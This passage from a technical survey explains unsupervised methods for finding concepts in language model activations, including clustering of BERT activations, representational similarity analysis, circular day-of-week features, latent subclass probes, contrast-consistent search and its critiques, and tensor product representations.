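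Thornton went further, concluding from work by Finch and Chater that cluster analyses like Elman's mainly describe the statistics of the training data. Finch and Chater had taken ordinary text from electronic discussion groups and counted, for each word, which common words appeared in the two positions before it and the two after it. Clustering the words by these counts, without a network, gave groups much like Elman's, and in some cases better ones. Elman's training data certainly contained the categories, because the program had built its sentences from them, for example by having only monsters, lions and the like eat people.

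Despite this objection, a familiar cluster is evidence that the network retains a regularity of its training text. Finch and Chater took their own result to mean that the network had successfully sampled these statistics, which a network could have failed to do. To claim that the network has an organisation of its own, a researcher would need to find clusters in the activations that the same method doesn't find in the text.

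### Concepts in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied the approach to a much larger network. They ran 250,000 news sentences through a 12-layer version of BERT and used Ward's criterion to cluster the word activations in each layer into 1,000 groups. Three annotators then looked at 279 of the groups from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 of them (87.1%) to be meaningful.

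The groups were often finer than any standard label scheme. Decimal numbers in percentages and decimal numbers in sums of money formed neighbouring groups in the tree, while the usual word-class labels put both in a single class of numbers. Other groups held land animals, sea animals or the names of football players. One group, which a researcher with a list of labels to test would probably not have included, put "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also contained "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that mentioned no woman.

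Dalvi and colleagues compared the groups with existing labelling schemes, counting a match if at least 90% of a group's words had the same label. Word classes matched 30% of the groups, capitalisation matched 23%, and no other scheme matched more than 10%. Merging the word classes into nine broad ones raised their share to 50%, so some of the mismatch arose because the original classes were narrower than the groups.

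At the input layer, the groups mainly reflected shared letter sequences, such as common beginnings and endings, while groups that matched word classes appeared mainly in the middle and upper layers. Because annotation is expensive, this comparison across layers used existing label schemes, so it could track only categories linguists had already defined.

Two choices affect how to read the 87%. First, Dalvi and colleagues counted a group as meaningful if its words had any linguistic relation in common, even if they all just began with "anti". Second, they selected which words to cluster. Clustering 200,000 activations takes about 400 gigabytes of memory, so they cut the data to about 210,000 occurrences. They dropped grammatical words like "the", words that occurred once and words that occurred more than ten times. An average group then had 210 occurrences, with at most ten of any one word,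 so it had to contain at least 21 different words. This largely ruled out groups made of a single repeated word before the clustering began.

Dalvi and colleagues also had to choose the number of groups. They tried two standard ways of choosing it automatically, found neither reliable, and settled on 1,000 to avoid both very large groups and many tiny ones. Fu and Lapata (2022), in *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, faced the same choice with a different method. They learned a set of vectors, called latent states, and assigned each word in a sentence to one of them, based on how well the state fitted the word's activation and followed the previous word's state. A second network then had to rebuild the sentence from the states alone, which forced the states to carry useful information. They used 2,000 states, because 100 grouped words with different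 roles together and 10,000 separated words with similar roles.

Fu and Lapata also ran a control that puts a figure like 87% in perspective. They replaced the learned states with fixed random vectors and counted how many states matched a word class, again at 90%:

| States | Matching a word class (of 2,000) | Share of word occurrences covered |
|---|---|---|
| From BERT's last layer | 804 | 53.2% |
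| From BERT's input layer | 673 | 65.3% |
| Fixed random vectors | 392 | 53.0% |

BERT's last layer produced twice as many matching states as the random vectors, but it did no better on the share of text covered. Fu and Lapata attribute the random vectors' result to the network that rebuilds the sentences, which is powerful enough to use even random states. Their procedure was also not entirely free of labels, because during training they kept the version of the model whose states matched the most existing labels. They acknowledge this as a slight bias.

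### Comparing two lists of similarities

A researcher may have no labels for individual inputs but still have a second system to compare the network with, such as another network, a brain or a linguistic theory. Activations from two systems can't be subtracted from each other, because their numbers mean different things and there may not even be equally many of them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, avoids the problem in three steps:

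1. Choose a set of items and, within the first system, measure the similarity of every pair.
2. Do the same within the second system, using whatever measure of similarity suits it.
3. Correlate the two lists of similarities.

Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, extended the method to syntax trees. In their slides on the same work, Chrupała and Alishahi introduce it with three pairs of phrases:

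| Pair | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| "A slice of pizza" and "A bowl of salad" | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| "Two dogs run" and "A kitty running" | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| "A yellow and white bird" and "A kitty running" | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The first list has a mean of 6, so its entries differ from the mean by 1, 2 and −3. The second has a mean of 6.57, with differences of −0.37, 2.43 and −2.07. Pearson's correlation multiplies the differences pair by pair, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

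r = (−0.37 + 4.87 + 6.20) / √(14 × 10.33) = 10.70 / 12.02 ≈ 0.89

Mostly the same phrases are alike in both systems, even though nobody has matched individual numbers in one to numbers in the other. Three pairs are far too few for a conclusion, because two unrelated lists of three normally distributed random numbers would have a correlation of 0.89 or more about 15% of the time.

### From similarities to syntax trees

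To apply the method to grammar, Chrupała and Alishahi needed a similarity between trees, and they used the number of fragments that two trees share. "The apple" is a noun phrase made of a determiner and a noun. Its tree has six fragments: the determiner with its word, the noun with its word, and the noun phrase with both words, either one or neither filled in. "The pear" also has six, and three of them are the same. The normalised similarity is the shared count divided by the square root of the product of each tree's count with itself:

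3 / √(6 × 6) = 0.5

Another setting, λ, controls how much large fragments count. They count as much as small ones at λ = 1 and less at λ = 0.5.

They tested the method first on a language whose structure they knew completely. It consisted of bracketed sums such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), with all results taken modulo 10, so that 3 + 7 gives 0 and the whole expression gives 8. They trained three networks on it. One computed the value of an expression, another the depth of its tree, and the third rewrote it with the operators in front. The table gives the RSA correlation between each network's activations and three descriptions of the expressions, with λ = 0.5 for the trees:

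| Network | Value | Depth | Shared tree fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.33 |
| Computes the value | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Computes the depth | 0.01 | 0.72 | −0.06 |
| Rewrites the expression | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The highest scores fall where they should. Rewriting an expression depends most on its structure, and that network's activations matched the trees best.

Surprisingly, the untrained network's score was clearly negative (−0.24 at λ = 1), which means that expressions with similar trees tended to have less similar activations before any learning. Chrupała and Alishahi's explanation is that most pairs have dissimilar trees but similar activations in the untrained network. That can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation ignores the overall level of each list of similarities. Their advice to judge learning by the difference between the trained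 and untrained scores, instead of by the trained score alone, is still sound.

The network that computes values is another example. It got nearly every value right, and the brackets affect the value, yet its correlation with the trees is 0.01. The correlation started at −0.33, so a near-zero score doesn't mean that the network learned nothing about the structure during training. RSA also compares the whole representation, so a structure that occupies a small part of it can have little effect on the score.

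They then turned to 2,002 English sentences from the web that annotators had parsed by hand. They replaced every word in the trees with the same placeholder, so that only syntax could make two trees similar. The networks were a 24-layer BERT and InferSent, a sentence encoder from 2017:

| Representation | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| InferSent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.00 |
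| InferSent, trained | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| BERT, best layer, untrained | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| BERT, best layer, trained | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| BERT, last layer, trained | 0.16 | 0.03 |

A list of word counts contains no word order or syntax, but it scored 0.18 at λ = 0.5, higher than BERT's last layer, probably because words such as "of" and "that" go with particular constructions. Under the stricter setting, the word counts fell to about zero and only the trained networks stayed above zero. The evidence for syntax in BERT therefore comes from the comparison with these baselines and from the middle-to-late layers, where the scores peaked.

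RSA still depends on hypotheses, both in the choice of comparison system and in the choice of items. A correlation with syntax trees measures agreement with one theory of syntax, under one choice of λ. And if longer sentences in the sample have deeper trees, a network that represents only length will also correlate with the trees. Length probably explains the untrained network's 0.23 for depth, because deeper expressions are longer.

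Chrupała and Alishahi also tried a version that describes each sentence by its similarity to 200 reference sentences, once according to the network and once according to the trees. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the tree similarities from the network similarities. BERT's best layer reached 0.70 at λ = 0.5, and word counts reached 0.50. This version can detect tree information that occupies only part of the representation, but it does so by training a probe, with tree similarities in place of labels.

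### Days on a circle

Clusters and correlations both leave out the shape that a set of activations forms. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They located the circle by looking for groups of related entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

A circle suits the week because the week has no end. If a network placed the days along a line at 1, 2 and so on up to 7, Tuesday would be 1 away from Monday and Sunday would be 6 away. On a circle, each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, so day k (with Monday as 0) has the coordinates (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)):

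| Day | Coordinates | Distance from Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.87 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.56 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.87 |

Tuesday and Sunday differ only in the sign of the second coordinate, so both are √(0.38² + 0.78²) = 0.87 from Monday. Moving two days ahead is a rotation by two-sevenths of a turn from any day, including Saturday, so the end of the week needs no special rule.

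A standard linear probe would not reveal the circle. If the probe has seven labels and each label's weights are that day's coordinates, its score for each label is the cosine of the angle between the activation and that day, which is highest for the correct day. The probe is perfectly accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the seven days lay in unrelated directions. Principal components can show the circle if the researcher keeps two of them. The circle varies equally in every direction of its plane, so the choice of axes is arbitrary, and a plot of the first coordinate alone would put Tuesday and Sunday in the same place. Engels and colleagues therefore treat the circle as one two-dimensional feature. Its coordinates aren't independent, since x² + y² = 1 leaves at most two possible values of y for each x.

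Seeing a circle is weaker evidence than it looks. The first two principal components of the seven days form a circle whenever the similarity between two days depends only on how many days separate them around the week and falls as that number grows. This is true whatever the similarity comes from. Thornton's objection applies here too, since days that are close together may simply occur in similar text. Interventions give stronger evidence. Engels and colleagues asked two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They found that changing the position on the circle changed the answer as expected from the circle.

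### Counting along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found a curved representation of a quantity that doesn't repeat. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the current line already has, although its input comes in tokens of different lengths. Its activations represent this count along a curve that winds through a few dimensions.

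The curve helps the model compare the current count with the width of the line. An attention head compares two vectors by their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If the count c and the width w both lay along one straight direction, the dot product would be proportional to c × w, so it would keep growing with c instead of peaking where the two are equal. For two points on a circle, the dot product is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the points coincide. Rotating one set of points by a fixed angle can move this peak to a few characters before the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that twist the curves in roughly this way to estimate how much room is left, and confirmed the account with interventions.

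To draw the curve, they averaged the activations for each character count and took the principal components of the averages. Although principal component analysis needs no labels, the averaging required labeling each activation with its character count, so someone first had to suspect that the model was counting characters.

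## Replacing full labels with a coarse label or a consistency rule

Differences between words tend to dominate clusters. A researcher can look past them by adding a little information, such as a yes-or-no label for each input or a logical rule that the answers must obey.

### Several ways to say yes

Michael and colleagues developed a method of the first kind, latent subclass learning. Take named entities, which are phrases that name a particular person, place, date and so on. A standard probe for entity types trains on the type of every entity. Their probe learns only which phrases are entities, but it has to reach "yes" through one of several latent classes. It computes a score Wᵢx for each class i, called a latent logit, where x is the output of a small hidden layer applied to the activations. It then combines the scores:

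P(yes) = sigmoid(log S), where S = exp(W₁x) + exp(W₂x) + … + exp(W_N x)

This simplifies to S / (1 + S). Suppose there are three classes and the logits for some phrase are 2, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.00 and 0.37, which sum to S = 8.76, so the probability of "yes" is 8.76 / 9.76, or about 0.90. Dividing each exponential by S gives each class's share of that probability, about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the phrase goes into the first class.

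Training on the yes-or-no labels alone doesn't make the probe use more than one class. A single class with a logit of 2.17 would give the same 0.90, so the probe can put every entity into one class and fit the labels just as well. Michael and colleagues therefore added two penalties based on entropy, which is 0 when one class has the entire share and log N when all N classes have equal shares. The instance penalty is the entropy of each input's shares, averaged over the inputs, and it is low when every input clearly belongs to one class. The batch penalty is log N minus the entropy of the average shares over a batch, and it is low when the batch as a whole uses all the classes equally.

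A case with two entities and two classes shows why the probe needs both:

| Shares for entity 1 | Shares for entity 2 | Instance penalty | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe can bring the instance penalty to zero by putting every input into one class, or the batch penalty to zero by spreading each input evenly over all classes. Both penalties reach zero only when it assigns different inputs to different classes.

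This is also what happened in practice. Michael and colleagues trained probes with 32 latent classes on the activations of BERT-large, a 24-layer version of BERT, and compared the classes with human entity types. For each entity, precision is the share of its latent class that has the same human label, and recall is the share of that human label's entities that are in the class. F1 combines the two averages. The effective number of classes counts a rarely used class as only a fraction of one:

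| Training | F1 | Effective classes | Classes in play per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.41 | 2.85 | 1.45 |
| Batch penalty only | 0.27 | 4.78 | 31.23 |
| Instance penalty only | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both penalties | 0.48 | 7.00 | 1.10 |
| Full supervision | 0.87 | 8.58 | 1.88 |

Putting all entities into one class gives an F1 of 0.23, which is the floor. The penalties lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no question from 96% to 88%. The 0.48 also depends partly on labels, because Michael and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties in each row by how well the results agreed with the human types.

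### Which human categories came back

For the main experiment they fixed both penalties at a weight of 1.5 and compared ELMo, BERT-large and a baseline that used only BERT's input-layer vectors, which contain no context. In four separate tasks, the probe had to recognise named entities, grammatical phrases, pairs of words linked by a grammatical dependency, and pairs of a verb and a phrase that plays a semantic role for it. The negative examples were similar but wrong, such as ordinary noun phrases for the entity task. They trained five probes each time and kept the one whose classes agreed best with those of the other four, so they didn't need human-defined types to choose it.

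| Task | F1, baseline | F1, ELMo | F1, BERT | Effective classes (ELMo, BERT, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.1, 7.5, 9.7 |
| Phrase types | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 10.2, 7.8, 7.2 |
| Dependencies | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 11.1, 11.2, 22.9 |
| Semantic roles | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 22.4, 18.7, 8.7 |

F1 alone is a poor guide here. The baseline has a slightly higher F1 on semantic roles because it used fewer than three effective classes, which keeps recall high. Its classes had almost no association with the human labels on any task when measured with a correction for chance.

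The scores for single entity types are more informative:

| Human label | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo's classes included a clear one for people, while BERT's tended to group people with countries and nationalities. Michael and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because BERT splits rare words, including many names, into pieces. They attribute the failures at the bottom of the table to the specialised knowledge these types require. Rarity could also matter, because the batch penalty favours classes of similar size and so works against types with few members.

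Some classes cut across the annotators' categories. The annotators had separated ordinal numbers ("third") from cardinal ones ("three"), but both networks' classes separated small numbers from large ones, with the border at roughly seven, and grouped the small cardinals with the ordinals. A supervised probe for the annotators' types could not have found this grouping.

With semantic roles, the classes largely separated PropBank's Arg0 and Arg1 (typically the agent and the patient) but split each into many classes. For Arg0, BERT's classes had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.17. This would fit if the network's roles were finer than PropBank's. But position alone would also separate Arg0 from Arg1, since Arg0 usually comes just before the verb and Arg1 just after it.

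The agreement of 0.48 is lower than the supervised 0.87, but it's better evidence about how the network organises entities. Training corrects a supervised probe whenever it confuses a person with a date, so the probe can learn the boundary by combining weak signals from thousands of numbers. Latent subclass learning gives people and dates the same label, "yes", so a class of people forms only if the activations make that split easy. Michael and colleagues describe the test as having high specificity and low power. A familiar category that the method recovers is probably prominent in the activations, but one it misses may still be there.

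A class with no human counterpart is harder to judge, because the penalties reward the probe for splitting examples into separate classes. On coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the human scheme has only one positive category, but the BERT probe used about 16 effective classes. The penalties can't be the whole cause, since the baseline used fewer than two under the same penalties. But someone still has to work out what the members of each class have in common, and the method doesn't help with that.

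### A rule in place of labels

Sometimes even a yes-or-no label is out of reach. If a language model has information that people lack, or repeats common misconceptions although its activations separate them from facts, human labels for "true" may be wrong exactly where they matter. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced the labels with a rule from logic, that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that obeys it:

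1. Write each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the network and save the activation of the last token.
3. Subtract the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the mean "No" activation from every "No" version. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the answer word itself.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, by minimising a loss averaged over all the pairs.

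The loss for one pair is:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term, for confidence, is small only when at least one of the two is near zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, or "Yes".

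A probe that gives 0 to every true statement and 1 to every false one also has a loss of zero, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used the test set's labels to pick the more accurate reading, though they also describe how one could in principle pick without labels.

They tested CCS on ten datasets, with questions about sentiment, topic, common sense and inference, where guessing is right half the time. The table gives the average accuracy over five models. They left a sixth out of the average because its training had included most of the datasets:

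| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that half are "Yes" | 67.2 |
| CCS | 71.2 |
| First principal component of the differences within pairs | 70.1 |
| Supervised probe | 83.7 |

Directions found on one dataset often worked on others with different answer words. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations stayed above 82%. This suggests a direction that tracks truth even when the model's output is false. Their footnote weakens this evidence a little, because correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual.

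### Other features obey the same rule

The argument for CCS relies on few features other than truth being consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be turned into a feature that is. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the other questions. Each pair of probabilities adds up to one and every probability is extreme, so the loss is zero, but the probe's answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

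A second theorem covers imperfect probes, using a corrected confidence term that squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. With this term, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and so do the flipped values, 0.1 and 0.8. Flipping any probe's outputs on the right questions can therefore turn it into a classifier for any other property without changing its loss.

These proofs are weaker than they may sound. They show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to compute them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and most of their case rests on experiments in which they planted a distraction in the text:

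- They added "Banana" to the end of half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, at random. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, unsupervised probes fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Principal components and clustering separated the two words instead, and so did many of the CCS runs, some of them perfectly.
- They inserted the opinion of a character, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review.
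- They described Alice as someone who gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and never stated her answer to the question at hand. Almost half of the CCS runs followed her on companies while staying accurate on other topics. The other methods mostly kept to the correct answer.

Supervised probes worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the information about the correct answer, but the unsupervised methods found something more prominent. In another test, without any planted distraction, telling the model to interpret questions literally changed the probes' accuracy noticeably on Chinchilla, though less systematically on other models.

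The hardest part of the objection concerns Alice, because a model that predicts internet text well probably represents the beliefs of many different people. Each person's beliefs are also roughly consistent under negation, so adding more rules of logic wouldn't single out what the model itself treats as true. Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few such features, which researchers could list and check. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, covering political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people, but neither side has counted them. The experiments with Alice also don't prove that the probes found a belief, since in the version with a stated opinion the probe may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

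### How a distraction gets past the rule

It's odd at first sight that "Banana" could satisfy the rule at all, because the word appears in both versions of a question and so can't give them opposite values. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it with a combined feature. Write the answer as 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and the planted word as 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose that the network also represents their product, which is the exclusive-or that defeated the linear probes in Othello:

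| Version | Answer | Word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive", "Banana" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "negative", "Banana" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| "positive", "Shed" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "negative", "Shed" | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The product has opposite values in the two versions of every review. Step 3 doesn't remove it, because its mean over all the "positive" versions is zero. A probe that reads the product satisfies the consistency rule, and its answers show which word the review ended with.

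To fix this, they average the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever differs between the versions, and cluster the averages. Ideally, one cluster holds the "Banana" reviews and another the "Shed" reviews. They then do the subtraction in step 3 within each cluster. Among the "positive" versions in the "Banana" cluster, the product is always 1, so subtracting the mean removes it. The variation due to truth remains, as long as each cluster has both positive and negative reviews. On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of the principal component from 0.51 to 0.81. A supervised probe reached 0.94.

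Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result with Alice's unstated opinion on any of three other models, and ordinary CCS was accurate on all three. They say their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from what the model attributes to someone else.

### What the loss really selects

If the consistency rule were what makes CCS work, removing it should ruin the method. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tried this on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS does well (accuracy in per cent):

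| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The confidence term mostly determines which direction the probe finds. A probe can return extreme probabilities only if the activations spread widely along its direction, so the term favours directions close to the first principal components. This explains why a plain principal component did nearly as well as the probe in the original experiments, and why Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave the same answers.

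The consistency term fails alone because it can be small for a trivial reason. Suppose that the two versions of a question score 0.02 and 0.01 along one direction, and 3 and −2.8 along another. After the sigmoid, the consistency loss is about 0.00006 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, so it slightly prefers the first, where nothing is opposed and everything is merely close to zero. Schouten and Bloem argue that the sum of the two scores should be small relative to the scores themselves. In one version of their method, each pair with scores a and b contributes

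(a + b)² − (a² + b²) = 2ab

and the best direction of unit length is the one with the lowest total. The first pair contributes 0.0004 and the second −16.8, so the preference now goes the right way. Finding this direction is an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no random starting point. That removes a real nuisance, because on one inference dataset the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on where training started. The new method matched CCS wherever CCS was stable and elsewhere fell between its best and worst runs.

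### From activations to the model's own labels

Later work with Burns as a co-author keeps the idea of consistency but drops the probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels with a high score on

U = α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled correct. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if U rises.

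Training on the resulting labels worked as well as training on the correct ones for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and for checking solutions to school maths problems. The method reached 80% accuracy at guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, compared with about 60% for human annotators. But when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because consistency can't lead to a preference that the model has no reason to associate with the question. The method also doesn't show where or how the activations encode a concept, so for studying representations it mainly adds evidence about which concepts are easy to elicit.

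### Stress tests in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, principal components and a relative of the label search that needs less compute, on data meant to be closer to real use. They also tested probes trained with labels on the easy task of comparing two numbers, hoping the probes would transfer.

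More prominent distractions lowered accuracy more. In maths problems, having a character agree with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by over ten points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. For politicians' statements, the prompt could ask about either political leaning or factual accuracy. When it asked about accuracy, nearly every method still agreed better with the labels for political leaning. The exception was a weighted combination of many principal components.

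CCS also assumes that the training data contains both true and false claims. If every claim is correct, the "Yes" version is always the true one, and step 3 subtracts truth along with the answer word. CCS and principal components did get worse on such data. When every claim was incorrect, however, they did at least as well as on balanced data, although by the same reasoning they should have failed. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. In a set of computer commands that were at least 99% harmless, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 AUROC at picking out the malicious ones. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

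In the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. All the methods gave the opinions and the maths similarly confident scores. Some of this data is artificial, as they admit. Combining several probes or adding the easy labels helped in places, but no method was reliable on any of the three challenges, and in real use there would be no correct labels to reveal the failure.

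### Using the failure to find features

A probe that finds the "wrong" feature can still be useful to someone who wants to know what a network represents and has no particular feature in mind. Schouten and Bloem therefore see Farquhar's objection as partly an advantage, since it makes CCS a search for any feature on which the paired texts differ. Their method returns a ranked list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs oppose each other along it. One large eigenvalue suggests that the pairs differ in a single feature, while several of similar size suggest that they differ in more.

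COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, was a case of the second kind. Each item describes an event and asks which of two others is the more likely cause or effect. The accuracy of CCS ranged from 51% to 68% depending on the starting point, and two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the items with the most extreme scores along the top direction. For "A man cut in front of me in the long line", "I confronted him" was at one end and "I smiled at him" was at the other. The direction tracked whether an event was unpleasant or pleasant, which nobody had set out to vary. The second direction picked the right choice 70% of the time, better than any run of CCS, but measuring that accuracy required COPA's labels.

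## Learning a symbolic structure from the activations

The sentences "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same words in different places. A single direction in activation space can separate true statements from false ones, but it doesn't explain how a network distinguishes these two sentences. A researcher may suspect that the network stores each word together with its place, but not know how places are defined. They could be numbered from the start of the sentence, numbered from the end, or based on grammatical positions such as subject and object. One way to find out is to write a formula for storing items in places, fit it to the activations, and see which kind of place fits best.

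### Fillers and roles

Researchers call the items in a sequence fillers and their places roles. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words, and the roles could be subject, verb and object. If a network only added up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, from 1990, avoids this by giving each role a vector too. Multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a matrix, their tensor product. The sum of these matrices represents the whole sequence.

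Take two fillers, 5 = (1, 2) and 7 = (3, 1), and two roles, first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). The table writes each matrix row by row, with a semicolon between the rows:

| Sequence | First item and its role | Second item and its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 | [1 0; 2 0] | [0 3; 0 1] | [1 3; 2 1] |
| 7, 5 | [3 0; 1 0] | [0 1; 0 2] | [3 1; 1 2] |

The sums differ, so the representation preserves the order. In the bag-of-words version, both items share the role (1, 0), so both sequences give [4 0; 3 0] and the order is lost.

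Multiplying the matrix by a role's vector recovers the filler. For example, [1 3; 2 1] times (1, 0) is (1, 2), the vector for 5. Each number in the result is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, so a linear probe can compute it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* derives probes from fitted formulas, and these probes are about as accurate as trained ones. If the role vectors aren't at right angles, the filler can still be recovered by multiplying by a different vector. For example, if the vector for second is (1, 1), then "5, 7" becomes [4 3; 3 1]. Multiplying by (1, 0) gives (4, 3), a mixture of the two fillers, but multiplying by (1, −1) gives (1, 2) again. A vector that recovers the filler exists for every role as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

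A trained network has no reason to line up its fillers in columns. Researchers therefore flatten the matrix into a list of numbers and allow a further linear map:

activation ≈ W · flatten(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f and r are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the tensor product, and the fit determines all the vectors along with W and b. Even with all of these fitted, the formula rules out many possible sets of activations. If roles are positions counted from the left, replacing the first letter Q with V must change the activation by the same vector whatever comes after it. The activation for "QMZ", minus that for "QS", plus that for "VS", must therefore equal the activation for "VMZ". This equation may not hold in a network with many nonlinear steps.

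### Testing role schemes written by hand

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested the formula on small recurrent networks that processed sequences of up to six digits. Each network had an encoder, which compressed the digits into one activation, and a decoder, which produced the output from that activation alone. For each role scheme, they did three things:

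1. They labeled every digit with its role under that scheme.
2. They fitted the formula to the encoder's activations.
3. They gave the formula's results to the decoder, without training it further, and counted how often the whole output was correct.

They called the result of the third step substitution accuracy. The table shows it for networks that had learned to copy a sequence, reverse it, sort it, or interleave it by taking digits alternately from the two ends. The second column gives each scheme's role for the 6 in "3, 1, 1, 6":

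| Role scheme | Role of the 6 | Copy | Reverse | Sort | Interleave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Fourth | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Right-to-left | Last | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Both directions | Fourth and last | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Neighbours | Between a 1 and the end | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Tree | Right branch, then right again | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
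| Bag of words | Same as every other digit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

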